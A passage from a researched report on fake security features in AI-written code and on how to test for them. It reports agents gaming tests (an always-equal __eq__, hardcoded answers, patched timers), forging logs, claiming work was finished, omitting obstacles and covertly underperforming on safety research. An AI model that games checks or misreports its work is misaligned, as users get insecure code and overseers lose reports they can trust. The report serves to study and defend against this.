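    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True
```

Python treats an `Answer` as equal to anything, so a test that compares it with the correct result will pass.

On the benchmark's simpler tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time. Matter reports that an instruction to stop and point out the contradiction cut this to 1%. On larger tasks in existing projects, the same instruction only reduced cheating from 66% to 54%, but letting the agent ask a person for help cut it to 9%.

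Other evaluations have found similar behaviour. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that some agents store the expected test answers in a table instead of writing the program, much as the assistant did in Privacy International's homeserver. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in about 1–2% of its tests of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI* describes how o3, asked to make a program run fast, instead replaced Python's timing functions so that the measured time was short.

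Rewards can't fully explain insecure code. In most of the single-attempt studies described earlier, models wrote insecure programs even though they had no tests to run against. A habit from training could carry over to such tasks, but laboratories rarely publish the tests and scores they train on, so outsiders can't trace a fake feature to a particular reward.

#### False reports of completed work

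If training rewards an agent for seeming to finish, it could also encourage false reports. Al Hasan and Biswas labeled 86 of their 547 incidents "deception", meaning that an agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. In 53 incidents the agent forged evidence, such as a test log, and in 50 it presented flawed or unchecked work with unjustified confidence. One agent described code as ready for production when it had 16 serious vulnerabilities to SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a user's input.

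Al Hasan and Biswas attribute 122 of the incidents to agents that pursued a measurable substitute for the goal, such as passing tests. They relied mostly on users' descriptions to judge this, because public issue reports rarely include a full record of what the agent did. Like the published cases described earlier, these reports can't show how often such failures occur.

Recent models still have this problem. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, one reason was that it explained less reliably what it had done during a task. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol that autumn, and its safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes both models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. A bcrypt library that wouldn't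 install is an obstacle of this kind, and the user would need to know about it.

### Knowledge that the model doesn't use

Models can often recognise the flaws in their own insecure code if someone asks, so a failure to recognise flaws doesn't fully explain why they write it. Blain and Noiseux asked five models for a security review of 89 programs that the models had written and a mathematical checker had proved vulnerable. The models identified 70 as vulnerable. Yet an instruction to follow good security practice had only reduced the share of vulnerable programs from 65% to 61%.

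The review result has weaknesses. All 89 programs were vulnerable, so a model that called everything insecure would have scored 100%. Blain and Noiseux also founded the company that makes the checker. But *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar result. Every script from the three AI tools it tested was vulnerable, and a review by Claude Code consistently found the common flaws.

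Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the final answer, can identify a risk and then fail to guard against it. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a program had to build a web address from a trusted domain and a prefix typed by the user. The model wrote in its reasoning that the characters `#` and `?` make a prefix invalid. It then drafted a check that looked only for slashes and empty text, reviewed the draft, described it as sufficient and delivered it unchanged. A user can get past this check by typing `evil.com#`. The host name ends at the `#`, so the program contacts evil.com instead of the trusted domain.

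Han and colleagues tested six reasoning models on 173 tasks. Where the reasoning mentioned security, between 5% and 61% of the working programs still failed a security test, depending on the model and the benchmark. The researchers then built a tool that scans the draft while the model is still reasoning and inserts a warning that names the flaw. They tested it with two models on tasks where those models had written vulnerable code, and the share of secure, working programs rose from below 15% to between 73% and 98%. The researchers had tuned the scanner's rules to these tasks, so it would probably catch fewer flaws elsewhere. Even so, the models could usually write a secure version once the warning named the flaw.

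### Security talk without security code

In *Décalage*, Mahmud, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) compared what small models write about security with what their code does. They used four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The models wrote C++ programs from 166 sections of public requirements documents, including those for a password manager and a police case-management system.

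Each model worked through every section twice, with a different prompt each time. One prompt began "Write C++ code." The other asked for "secure, robust, and defensive" code and mentioned input validation, memory safety and safe handling of resources. Both prompts told the model to explain each function in three to six short steps before writing it. The models wrote 5,145 functions in total.

| Measure | General prompt | Secure prompt |
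|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps about validation, memory, threats or prevention | 7.1% | 18.1% |
| Functions that are stubs | 27.8% | 28.5% |
| Functions with a recognisable check | 22.9% | 39.2% |
| Functions with no such check, among those whose reasoning mentions one | 66.5% | 50.1% |

The last two rows leave out functions with an empty body or only a placeholder comment.

The secure prompt more than doubled the amount of reasoning about security, and little of the increase came from repeating the prompt's phrases. More functions also contained a check, but the prompt didn't reduce the number of stubs. Half of the functions whose reasoning mentioned a check still had none that the researchers' software could recognise.

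In one case, a model had to write a function that validates a website's HTML, the code that defines a web page. Its reasoning described parsing the HTML and scanning it for harmful content, and named two libraries for the job. But the function contained only comments and `return true`, so it would accept any page.

The extra reasoning also looks more like general caution than analysis of the task. Reasoning increased about as much for requirements unrelated to security as for security requirements, while the share of steps that referred to specific code fell from 46.5% to 38.2%. Under the secure prompt, the share of functions that one model marked as placeholders, with phrases such as "in a real implementation", rose from 4.8% to 9.9%.

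Mahmud and colleagues also asked the models to repair their code using compiler errors. For three of the models, two rounds of repair cut the share of missing or stub functions from about 28% to 17% under the general prompt, but more than 80% of the sections remained unusable. The fourth model hardly improved. With one model, the number of sections that compiled fell from 33 to 24, because replacing a stub with real code can introduce errors. So an agent that only has to make a program compile has a reason to leave stubs in place.

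These percentages are approximate because software classified the functions by looking for patterns in the text. In a sample that two people reviewed, the software had flagged 60 functions as stubs. One reviewer agreed about 39 of them and the other about 49. Nobody checked the last row of the table by hand. It may exaggerate the gap, because any step containing the word "ensure" counted as mentioning a check, though the researchers had dropped that word from another measure as too generic. It may also understate the gap, because any check in the function counted, even if it wasn't the one the model had described.

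The models were also far weaker than those in commercial coding agents, so those agents may leave fewer stubs. The reasoning was text the model wrote before the code, not a record of how it produced the code. Mahmud and colleagues conclude only that such reasoning is poor evidence of what a function does.

### Hallucination, reward hacking or deception

People disagree about what to call these failures. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Mike Caulfield, who teaches people to check information online, as saying that the term "hallucination" has become "nearly worthless". Caulfield objects to using it for every error and would keep it for claims that a model makes up from nothing. By that definition, a function named after bcrypt that contains no bcrypt is a hallucination, but a call to SHA-256 that is merely a poor choice for passwords is not.

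Willison has also called hallucinations in code the least dangerous mistakes that language models make. He was referring mainly to invented functions and libraries, so his claim doesn't apply to fake security features that run without error.

"Hallucination" is a reasonable default term when only the finished code is available, because it implies nothing about intent. An investigator would need evidence that the scoring influenced a fake feature before calling it reward hacking. The webhook case provides that evidence, because the agent changed the expected signature to match its invented key. For a fake bcrypt function written in a single attempt with no visible tests, the evidence would have to come from information about the model's training.

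Showing that a model was deceptive requires even stronger evidence. OpenAI, in research with the evaluation company Apollo Research, defines covert actions as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". It is difficult to establish that the behavior was deliberate. Finding a case where a model notes in its reasoning that encryption is missing, then reports that it is finished, would help. An experiment could also test whether an agent makes more false reports when it has reason to think nobody will check.

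Matter's logs come close to showing intent, because some agents quoted the rule against stand-ins before they broke it. But those agents also described the stand-in as a legitimate part of the set-up, and Matter cautions that the logs record what an agent wrote, not necessarily why it acted. Al Hasan and Biswas likewise say that their "deception" label describes a pattern in the output, not intent. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra did less work on coding tasks framed as safety research without telling the user. That behaviour is different but looks similar from outside, and an OpenAI researcher quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* saw no evidence that it was strategic.

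Some fakes contain evidence that the model was not trying to deceive the user. In the token-storage function described earlier, anyone who opens the file can see the substitution from the comment "Base64, for demo".

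## Why reviewers, tests and scanners miss it

The comment "Base64, for demo" helps only someone who reads it, and programmers rarely read a large program line by line. They look at a function's name and a few familiar pieces of code, guess what the function does, and often skip the body unless something seems wrong. Most tests and automatic scanners don't make up for this, because they don't check whether a function's name matches what it does.

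### Names and landmarks

Researchers who study how programmers understand code call these landmarks beacons. An experienced programmer who sees a few lines that swap two items in a list, for example, might guess that the program sorts something. Such guesses are usually right, so relying on beacons saves time. But in experiments published in 1991, Susan Wiedenbeck found that a beacon inserted where it didn't belong could make programmers misjudge what a program did.

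Poor variable names can do similar harm. In an experiment published in 2017, Eran Avidan and Dror Feitelson asked nine professional developers to work out what six functions from real software did. Some developers saw the original variable names and others saw single letters. For three of the functions, the original names gave no significant advantage over single letters because they were poor or even misleading.

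The fake bcrypt function described earlier contains many beacons, including its name and its `$2b$` prefix. No published experiment seems to have tested whether these beacons fool reviewers, so the older results are only indirect evidence that they would.

Knowing that AI wrote the code may not help reviewers much. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which software engineers looked longer at code labelled as written by a language model, but reviewed it no more thoroughly. Some used the prompt as a guide to what the code should do. This is a sensible way to find missing features, but it could lead reviewers to accept a fake. A reviewer who reads "hash the password with bcrypt" and then finds a function called `bcrypt_hash` may well assume the code does what the prompt asked.

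### What people accept in security code

In most experiments on security code, participants write the code rather than review it. The results are still relevant, because the same people review their colleagues' work and decide whether to accept an assistant's suggestions.

*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) describes a laboratory study from before AI assistants. Half of the participants thought the study was about how easy certain Java tools were to use, and the other half knew it was about storing passwords securely. *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the 20 computer science students who took part, everyone who hadn't been asked for security stored the passwords in plain text.

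Reviewers can miss insecure code because of misconceptions as well as inattention. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) reports that developers who stored passwords insecurely thought they were following best practice. A reviewer with the same misconceptions would approve the same code.

Perry and colleagues ran the best-known study of AI assistants and security. As Yardim and colleagues describe it, 47 students and professionals worked on security tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Those with an assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe it was secure. The assistant ran on codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT.

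A newer experiment also found overconfidence, but couldn't attribute it to AI. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), no participant wrote fully secure code, with or without the assistant GitHub Copilot. Most were still confident in their code, even though they knew the researchers would check its security. In a task on encrypted connections, only three people without Copilot and one with it acknowledged that their solution was insecure. Copilot had no statistically significant effect on these self-assessments.

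The experiment most similar to reviewing a weak password hash is in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025). The researchers gave a password storage task to 76 freelance developers, most of whom used a ChatGPT-like assistant rigged to suggest MD5. Of those warned that the suggestion was insecure, 32% still accepted weak code, often with confidence. Many programmers know to avoid MD5, so the name alone should have made them suspicious, but a reviewer looking at a fast hash labelled bcrypt doesn't have that clue.

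#### Where the experiments conflict

Other studies found that AI did little harm or even helped. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues hired 159 developers to build the login and link-management parts of a small website, and asked them all to pay attention to security. A third worked without AI, a third with the free version of Google's Gemini and a third with the paid version.

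Among the working submissions, 40.4% of those written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 17.1% of those written with the free version of Gemini and 20% with the paid one. This fits the earlier evidence that models usually call a real password hash when a library is available. But Gemini hardly helped with some other protections. More than 90% of submissions in every group were open to cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend. The overall security scores didn't differ significantly between the groups.

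Jost and colleagues also summarise two older studies whose findings differ from Perry's. In one, 58 students wrote a shopping list program in C, and those with an AI model made security mistakes at most 10% more often than those without. In the other, with 25 participants, Copilot made no difference on an easier problem, but its use was associated with more secure solutions on a harder one.

*How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans to LLM-generated* (2026) calls the results fragmented and says they vary with study design. The studies tested models several years apart, and only some of the tasks have a well-known library solution. The instructions matter too. In an online experiment with 80 freelancers, Yardim and colleagues found that asking for secure storage significantly improved the results. Participants who were also told to use AI did better than people who worked without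 it.

Outside experiments, people often don't ask for security. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional software engineers and then watched them use an AI assistant on security-related tasks. None of them mentioned a security requirement in the first prompt, including those who had just described the relevant danger in the interview. They also trusted security code about as much as routine code. Bappy and colleagues conclude that engineers now think about security when they review code instead of when they write it. If so, reviewers have to catch more than they used to while also getting busier.

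### More code for each reviewer

At most software companies, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the change becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

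The company reached its target after ten months. Because the number of active developers also changed, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
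|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers who handle twice as many changes, each of them larger, probably read fewer function bodies, although a careful reader may also approve code without commenting.

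He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. These results are reassuring about ordinary bugs but provide little evidence about fake security features, because developers normally undo a change when something visibly breaks, and a fake security feature doesn't break anything.

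When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. The decline in human review therefore seems to have affected all code.

Two other studies offer similar but less precise evidence. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports, from interviews with 24 developers who do a lot of reviewing, that the extra volume can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Most respondents to the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also said they had more pull requests to review.

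*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects on GitHub. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few people who submit a lot of AI-written code may account for it.

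### Why a fake passes its own tests

In *Aware but Unprepared* (2025), a study of students who used AI-written code, two students explained their trust in its security with the words "The code is working." They were a small minority of the 61 who answered, but many test suites rest on the same assumption. A typical login test might look like this:

```python
def test_login():
    stored = bcrypt_hash("correct horse")
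    assert bcrypt_verify("correct horse", stored)
    assert not bcrypt_verify("wrong horse", stored)
```

Suppose H(p, s) is whatever the function computes from a password p and a salt s. `bcrypt_verify` recomputes H and compares the result with the stored one, so the two assertions check the following:

```
H(p, s)  =  H(p, s)        the right password works
H(q, s)  ≠  H(p, s)        a wrong password q does not
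```

The first line is true of any function that returns the same output for the same input, and the second is true of any function that returns different outputs for the two passwords. Neither depends on bcrypt, so a function that stored the password spelled backwards would pass both. Trying a million random passwords instead of two wouldn't help, because the same wrong function would still produce both sides of every comparison.

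The usual test for encryption checks that decrypting an encrypted message returns the original. Base64 passes this test, and so does code that returns the message unchanged.

A more suspicious tester can catch some fakes cheaply. The table shows how three of them would do on simple tests.

| Test | Salted SHA-256 called bcrypt | Base64 called encryption | A signature check that always answers "valid" |
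|---|---|---|---|
| It accepts or recovers its own output | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A wrong password, wrong key or altered message fails | Passes | Fails, because there is no key | Fails |
| The same input gives a different result each time | Passes | Fails | Doesn't apply |

The fake bcrypt passes every test that applies to it. It would also pass a check that the output has 60 characters and starts with `$2b$12$`. Code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during its tests, doesn't reveal the problem either, because the fake has no branches and the short login test above runs every line of it.

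The fake's speed could reveal it, but programmers commonly lower the work factor to make tests finish quickly, so a fast test looks normal.

When a coding agent writes both a function and its tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both. An agent that mistakenly thinks `rounds=12` means 12 passes may write a loop with 12 passes and then a test that confirms there are 12, so the test doesn't catch the error.

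The error would probably be noticed if a different program had to read the output. The home-made encryption in Privacy International's chat client was exposed this way, because no other client could read the messages. Password hashes and files that a server encrypts for its own use rarely get this accidental check, because usually only the program that wrote them reads them.

### Why scanners stay silent

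A static analyser searches source code for patterns that experts have listed as dangerous. It can find a call to `eval` on text that a user typed, or a database command glued together from user input, because the dangerous code is there to match. A missing protection often leaves nothing to match:

```python
def verify_signature(message, signature, public_key):
    return True
```

Many harmless functions contain `return True`. To flag this one, an analyser would have to compare what the function does with what its name implies it should do.

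Some fakes contain a suspicious call. GitHub's CodeQL has a rule against using SHA-256 on passwords, so it might flag the simplest fake bcrypt, but for the weak hash, not the false name. It would be less likely to flag the fake Argon2 function, which calls PBKDF2, an acceptable password hash. Running a loop 12 times instead of 4,096 is ordinary arithmetic, not a suspicious call.

Rahman and colleagues measured how much the common analysers Bandit, Semgrep, Cppcheck and Flawfinder miss. They counted a warning only if it concerned the kind of weakness the task's security test covered. The analysers gave such a warning for 15% of the insecure working programs and 12% of the secure ones.

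Those two figures are so close that a warning has little value as evidence. About 37% of the working programs in the study were insecure. Among 1,000 typical programs, then:

```
374 insecure  × 15%  =  56 with a warning
626 secure    × 12%  =  75 with a warning

Insecure, given a warning:     56 / 131   =  43%
Insecure, given no warning:    318 / 869  =  37%
```

A clean result from an analyser barely changes the estimated chance that the code is secure. Rahman and colleagues also used the analysers to choose between several programs for the same task, with at least one secure and one insecure program in each set. Picking the program with the fewest relevant warnings gave a secure one 55.7% of the time, compared with 54.0% for a random choice.

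These results are somewhat hard on the analysers, because no scanner can know about the unstated limits that some of the security tests enforced.

Results for cryptography are no better, though the sample is small. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* reports that CodeQL ran 38 security queries on the 56 programs that compiled and gave two warnings, both false alarms. Missing the crash risk described earlier is understandable for a general scanner, but CodeQL also missed the repeated nonce and the key in the source code.

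Scanners can raise false alarms on this kind of code. Rust programmers often set a nonce to all zeros, then fill it with random bytes on the next line. A scanner that doesn't connect the two lines will report a fixed nonce in a safe program. Bappy and colleagues cite earlier research that found developers avoid static analysers because the warnings don't give enough context to act on.

Blain and Noiseux ran CodeQL on 90 C and Python programs that their mathematical checker had proved vulnerable, and CodeQL flagged none of them. Their company makes the checker, which competes with CodeQL, and many of the flaws involved memory and arithmetic, not cryptography. Still, the result shows that a clean scan can mean little for flaws the scanner's rules don't cover.

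Ren calls a program "FSC-hard" if it works, gets no warnings from static analysis tools and is still open to attack. Ren considers this the most deceptive situation because a working program already looks secure, and the lack of warnings seems to confirm it.

### Whether AI reviewers catch it

A language model that reviews code isn't limited to a fixed list of patterns, so it could in principle detect that a function called `bcrypt_hash` never runs bcrypt. Companies increasingly rely on such reviewers, as the 84% figure in He and colleagues' study shows.

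*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) examines "silent failures", which are repairs that pass their functional checks but leave or create a security hole. The researchers ran seven agent systems on 150 Python tasks, which gave 1,030 usable runs. Bandit and a risk score flagged 252 suspicious results, and the researchers confirmed 170 of them by reading the code.

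In 82 of the 170 cases, the agent left out a protection that the task required. In 36 it added one that was incomplete or easy to get around, and in 52 it introduced a new weakness. One agent had to fix a program that ran outside input as an operating system command. It renamed some variables and checked the length of the input, but kept the dangerous call. The result looked like a repair, and it passed the tests because they used only harmless input.

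Systems that divide the work among several agents, such as a planner, an engineer and a reviewer, produced 115 of the 170 failures. In 87 of those, a reviewer agent was involved and the flaw still reached the final program. In one case, the planner omitted the requirement that users could open files only in a certain folder. The engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the result after checking that all the requested functions were there.

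This doesn't show that AI reviewers are useless, because the 170 cases exclude programs in which a reviewer caught the flaw and the engineer fixed it. The study can't show what scanners miss either, because a scanner or the risk score had flagged every case. The researchers also chose tasks partly to find more examples of particular failures, so 170 out of 1,030 isn't a general failure rate.

All seven systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old in 2026. The reviewers therefore had the same knowledge and tendencies as the engineers they were checking. On 26 tasks, at least three systems made the same kind of mistake, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 failures. Shared blind spots would explain this, but so would difficult tasks or misleading prompts.

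Evidence on newer reviewers is mixed. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested Copilot's review feature on code with known vulnerabilities. The feature often missed serious ones and mostly commented on style and typing errors. That was in September 2025, and the product may have improved since.

Rahman and colleagues tested a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on programs from 148 tasks. At the same false-alarm rate of 12%, it flagged 21% of the insecure programs, only slightly more than the 18% flagged by the much less capable static analysers.

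The same model did well when asked instead to locate the flaw in programs known to be insecure, ranking the vulnerable line first in 70% of cases. But this test covered only flaws that a static analyser could attach to a particular line, so it contained relatively few missing checks. The models in Blain and Noiseux's review experiment also had an easier task than a real reviewer, because every program they were given was vulnerable. These results suggest that AI reviewers are fairly good at explaining a visible flaw but much worse at deciding whether an ordinary-looking program is missing something.

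False labels could mislead AI reviewers as well as people. As a precaution, Rahman and colleagues' auditing method removed all comments from a program before examining it, because a comment such as "prevent path traversal" might lead the auditing model to accept the claim instead of checking the code. They didn't report how much difference this made. The method left function names in place, so the auditing model would still have seen the name `bcrypt_hash`.

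### Would a specialist notice at once?

Someone who knows how bcrypt works and reads the simplest fake should quickly recognise the problem, since its few lines contain one call to SHA-256 and nothing resembling Blowfish. Experts soon found the flaws in Cloudflare's server and in Bitchat, which supports this to some extent, but they were looking for faults in software that was already in the news.

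In studies of less specialised developers, experience did not consistently go with better security. In Jost and colleagues' experiment, people who reported some security experience scored 1.95 out of 5 on average, and those without any scored 2.20, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. General programming experience was associated with more secure code, and some experienced participants described checking Gemini's suggestions against what they knew. Bappy and colleagues found that engineers' years of work before AI tools arrived did not reliably predict how well they handled security.

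Neither study tested specialists. "Security experience" in Jost and colleagues' survey could mean a single course, and only three of the 159 participants had a degree in IT security. The participants in that survey were also writing code, with or without help, rather than reviewing a finished function. Perry and colleagues' results favour expertise slightly more, because participants with security experience were less likely to trust and copy the assistant's answers. No published experiment seems to have measured how long cryptographers take to notice a fake bcrypt.

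Even a specialist would need more than a glance to spot some fakes. In the version that runs 12 passes instead of 4,096, everything else can be correct. To catch the error, the reader has to remember that bcrypt's cost is an exponent, so a cost of 12 means 2^12 passes.

The reviewer also has to be a specialist and has to read the function's body. In He and colleagues' study, 68% of pull requests got a human review. Suppose, using figures invented for this example, that half of those reviewers read the body of a password function and that one in five knows bcrypt well enough to recognise a fake.

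```
0.68 × 0.5 × 0.2  =  0.068
```

Reviewers would catch about one fake in 15. If every reviewer were a specialist who recognised every fake they read, they would catch 34%.

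## How to check that a security feature is real

Anyone who doubts a security function can test it instead of relying on a reviewer to notice the problem. The fake `bcrypt_hash` passes its own round-trip test and contains little that static analysers can match, but it fails several checks that take a programmer a few minutes. Methods that need special software or a specialist find subtler faults.

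### Trace the call to a maintained library

The easiest check is to find the line that runs bcrypt. A programmer searches the project for an imported bcrypt library, then follows the code from the login page to the call. The fake function imports `base64`, `hashlib`, `hmac` and `os`, which all come with Python and don't contain bcrypt. To run bcrypt, the function would have to contain the whole algorithm, including the 1,042 numbers that fill Blowfish's tables, and it is far too short.

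The same search also finds home-made random number generators. In *What do LLMs mean for GnuPG?*, the programmer Robert Hansen (2026) reports that when he asked Claude to rewrite an old password generator in the language Rust, it wrote a linear feedback shift register instead of using an established secure generator. A linear feedback shift register is a simple calculation whose output looks random, but if the register holds n bits, anyone who sees 2n bits of output can work out the rest.

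An import line is not proof, however. The program may import bcrypt and never call it, or call it with a very low cost. The name may also refer to something else. If the project contains its own file called `bcrypt.py`, Python will often load that file instead of the library. This line prints the location of the file that Python really loaded:

```python
import bcrypt; print(bcrypt.__file__)
```

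Matter's experiments showed that an agent that can't install a package may write a stand-in under the same name, so the installed package is worth comparing with the official one. A library should also have a current maintainer, unlike the library the assistant chose for Privacy International's chat client.

### Compare the output with a published answer

A known-answer test gives the function an input for which someone has already published the correct output. Such a pair is called a test vector. The genuine bcrypt string in the worked example comes from the password `abc123xyz`, so it can serve as one:

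```python
def test_known_answer():
    made = bcrypt_hash("abc123xyz", 12, "R9h/cIPz0gi.URNNX3kh2O")
    assert made[29:] == "PST9/PgBkqquzi.Ss7KIUgO2t0jWMUW"
```

The tester supplies the salt, because a random one would change the result, and compares only the last 31 characters, which hold that result. If a function doesn't let the caller choose a salt, the tester can give the password and the complete published string to the function that checks logins.

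The fake fails because SHA-256 produces different characters. The version that runs 12 passes instead of 4,096 also fails, although a reviewer could easily miss the error. The 31 characters represent 184 bits, so a wrong function would match by chance about once in 2^184 attempts.

NIST runs a programme that tests cryptographic software in this way on a much larger scale. *ACVP Symmetric Block Cipher Algorithm JSON Specification* (Celi and Hammett, 2026) describes its current tests for AES, one of which runs 100 rounds of 1,000 encryptions. Within a round, each encryption depends on earlier results, and each round's results determine the next round's key, so a mistake that affects only a few inputs is likely to make every later result wrong. Professional software needs such tests too. NIST reported in 2012 that 27% of the algorithms submitted for voluntary testing had security flaws, which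 the vendors corrected during testing.

A program can still pass validation tests by cheating. *The Random Number Generator Validation System (RNGVS)* (Bassham and Keller, 2005) states that NIST designed the RNGVS tests to find accidental errors, not deliberate misrepresentation. An agent that can read the expected answers can write them into the program, as the assistant did in Privacy International's homeserver. The tester should keep some test vectors where the agent can't read them.

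Where the test runs also matters. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) describes a fault in libcrux-ml-dsa, a signature library whose developers had mathematically verified parts of the code. Given the same starting value, the library produced different keys on a Mac and a Linux server. The fault was in an unverified substitute for an instruction that the server's processor lacked. A known-answer test on the developer's Mac could have passed while the server produced wrong keys.

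#### Hansen's objection to test vectors

In the GnuPG discussion, another participant suggested accepting AI-written code if it followed programming standards and passed published test vectors. Hansen replied that he had implemented many cryptographic algorithms and that passing test vectors did little to reassure him. By contrast, he recalled a team that had written AES in Java and mathematically proved it correct, which took two and a half years. Claude's password generator had passed clippy, Rust's usual checker for poor code, even though its random numbers were insecure.

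Hansen is right that test vectors don't establish the overall quality of an implementation. They cover a tiny fraction of possible inputs. They don't show whether the program erases passwords from memory, or whether it takes longer for some keys than others, which can help an attacker guess the key. Because the test supplies the salt or nonce, it also can't show that the application always uses the same one. Nor does a passing test show that the application calls the tested function.

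Someone who suspects that a bcrypt function is fake can find out almost conclusively whether it computes bcrypt by running a few test vectors that whoever wrote the function hasn't seen. This test is worth running even though it doesn't prove that the rest of the program is sound.

### Exchange outputs with another program

Another way to get correct answers is to generate them with an independent implementation. In Python, the `bcrypt` package can serve this purpose:

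```python
def test_other_library():
    ours = bcrypt_hash("correct horse")
    assert bcrypt.checkpw(b"correct horse", ours.encode())

    theirs = bcrypt.hashpw(b"correct horse", bcrypt.gensalt(12))
    assert bcrypt_verify("correct horse", theirs.decode())
```

In the first half of the test, the library checks a hash made by the suspect code. In the second half, the suspect code checks a hash made by the library. The fake fails both. The two halves catch different faults, since a `bcrypt_verify` that accepted every password would pass the second. For encryption, the suspect code and the library should each be able to decrypt what the other has encrypted.

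Unlike fixed vectors, this test can use new random passwords every time, so an agent can't store the answers in advance. Quarkslab's *Differential fuzzing for cryptography* describes an automated version that sends the same inputs to two implementations and compares their outputs. According to Quarkslab, it could find a bug like one in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. In one mode of AES, OpenSSL sometimes left several bytes unencrypted because an instruction tested for "less than" instead of "less than or equal".

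Two programs can also produce matching output while sharing the same bad practice. The aes-js and pyaes libraries, for example, have the same unsafe default starting value. If both used it to encrypt the same message with the same key, their outputs would match, but encrypting a second message with that key and starting value would be unsafe in either library. A match proves little if the supposedly independent program uses the same library.

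### Measure the time and the memory

Each step of bcrypt's cost setting should double the work, which a short script can measure:

```python
for cost in range(9, 14):
    start = time.process_time()
    bcrypt_hash("correct horse", cost)
    print(cost, time.process_time() - start)
```

`process_time` counts only the time the processor spends on the program, not the time it spends waiting. A function that merely waited would look slow on a stopwatch, but an attacker could delete the wait. Repeating each measurement several times helps, because other programs can disturb a single one.

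The increase from cost 12 to cost 13 distinguishes the versions described earlier:

```
Real bcrypt:                 8,192 / 4,096  =  2.00 times as long
Loop with `rounds` passes:      13 / 12     =  1.08 times as long
Salted SHA-256:                  1 / 1      =  1.00 times as long
```

A fake bcrypt function that runs SHA-256 in a loop 2^cost times takes twice as long each time the cost rises by one, just as real bcrypt does, but it is much faster. At cost 12, real bcrypt takes a few tenths of a second on an ordinary computer, while 4,096 SHA-256 hashes take a few thousandths. The tester should therefore compare the function's time with that of a genuine bcrypt library on the same machine, using the live application's settings rather than the test settings.

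A test of Argon2 should measure peak memory, the most that the program uses at any moment. Setting `m=65536` should add about 64 MiB, and doubling `m` should add about 64 MiB more. Each measurement needs a new run of the program because the recorded peak never falls during a run. On Linux, `/usr/bin/time -v` reports the peak as the maximum resident set size. The fake `argon2id_hash`, which runs PBKDF2, would use almost the same small amount of memory at every setting.

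A program could also reserve 64 MiB, fill it with zeros and never use it in the hash. The measured memory use would look right, but an attacker could skip the allocation. A known-answer test would expose this fake, so it is best to use both checks.

### Test what an attacker must not be able to do

Some functions have no published answers, for example because an application uses its own message format. A tester can then check properties that any correct version must have. Three are especially useful:

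- Two hashes of the same password should differ.
- Decryption should fail if anyone has altered the encrypted message.
- A signature check should reject a changed message, a changed signature and a signature made with someone else's key.

A small example shows why the second property matters. Suppose a program encrypts "pay 10" with AES in CTR mode, which provides no authentication. In the usual computer code for text, the characters 1 and 9 differ in a single bit:

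```
"1"  =  00110001
"9"  =  00111001
```

CTR mode encrypts each bit separately, so an attacker who doesn't know the key can change "pay 10" to "pay 90" by flipping one bit of the encrypted text. A good test flips a bit in every byte of the encrypted text, one at a time, and checks that decryption gives an error each time. A test that alters only the first byte could miss a program that authenticates only part of the message.

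The fake bcrypt has the first property because its salt is real. Changing only the cost should also change the final characters, but in the fake it doesn't.

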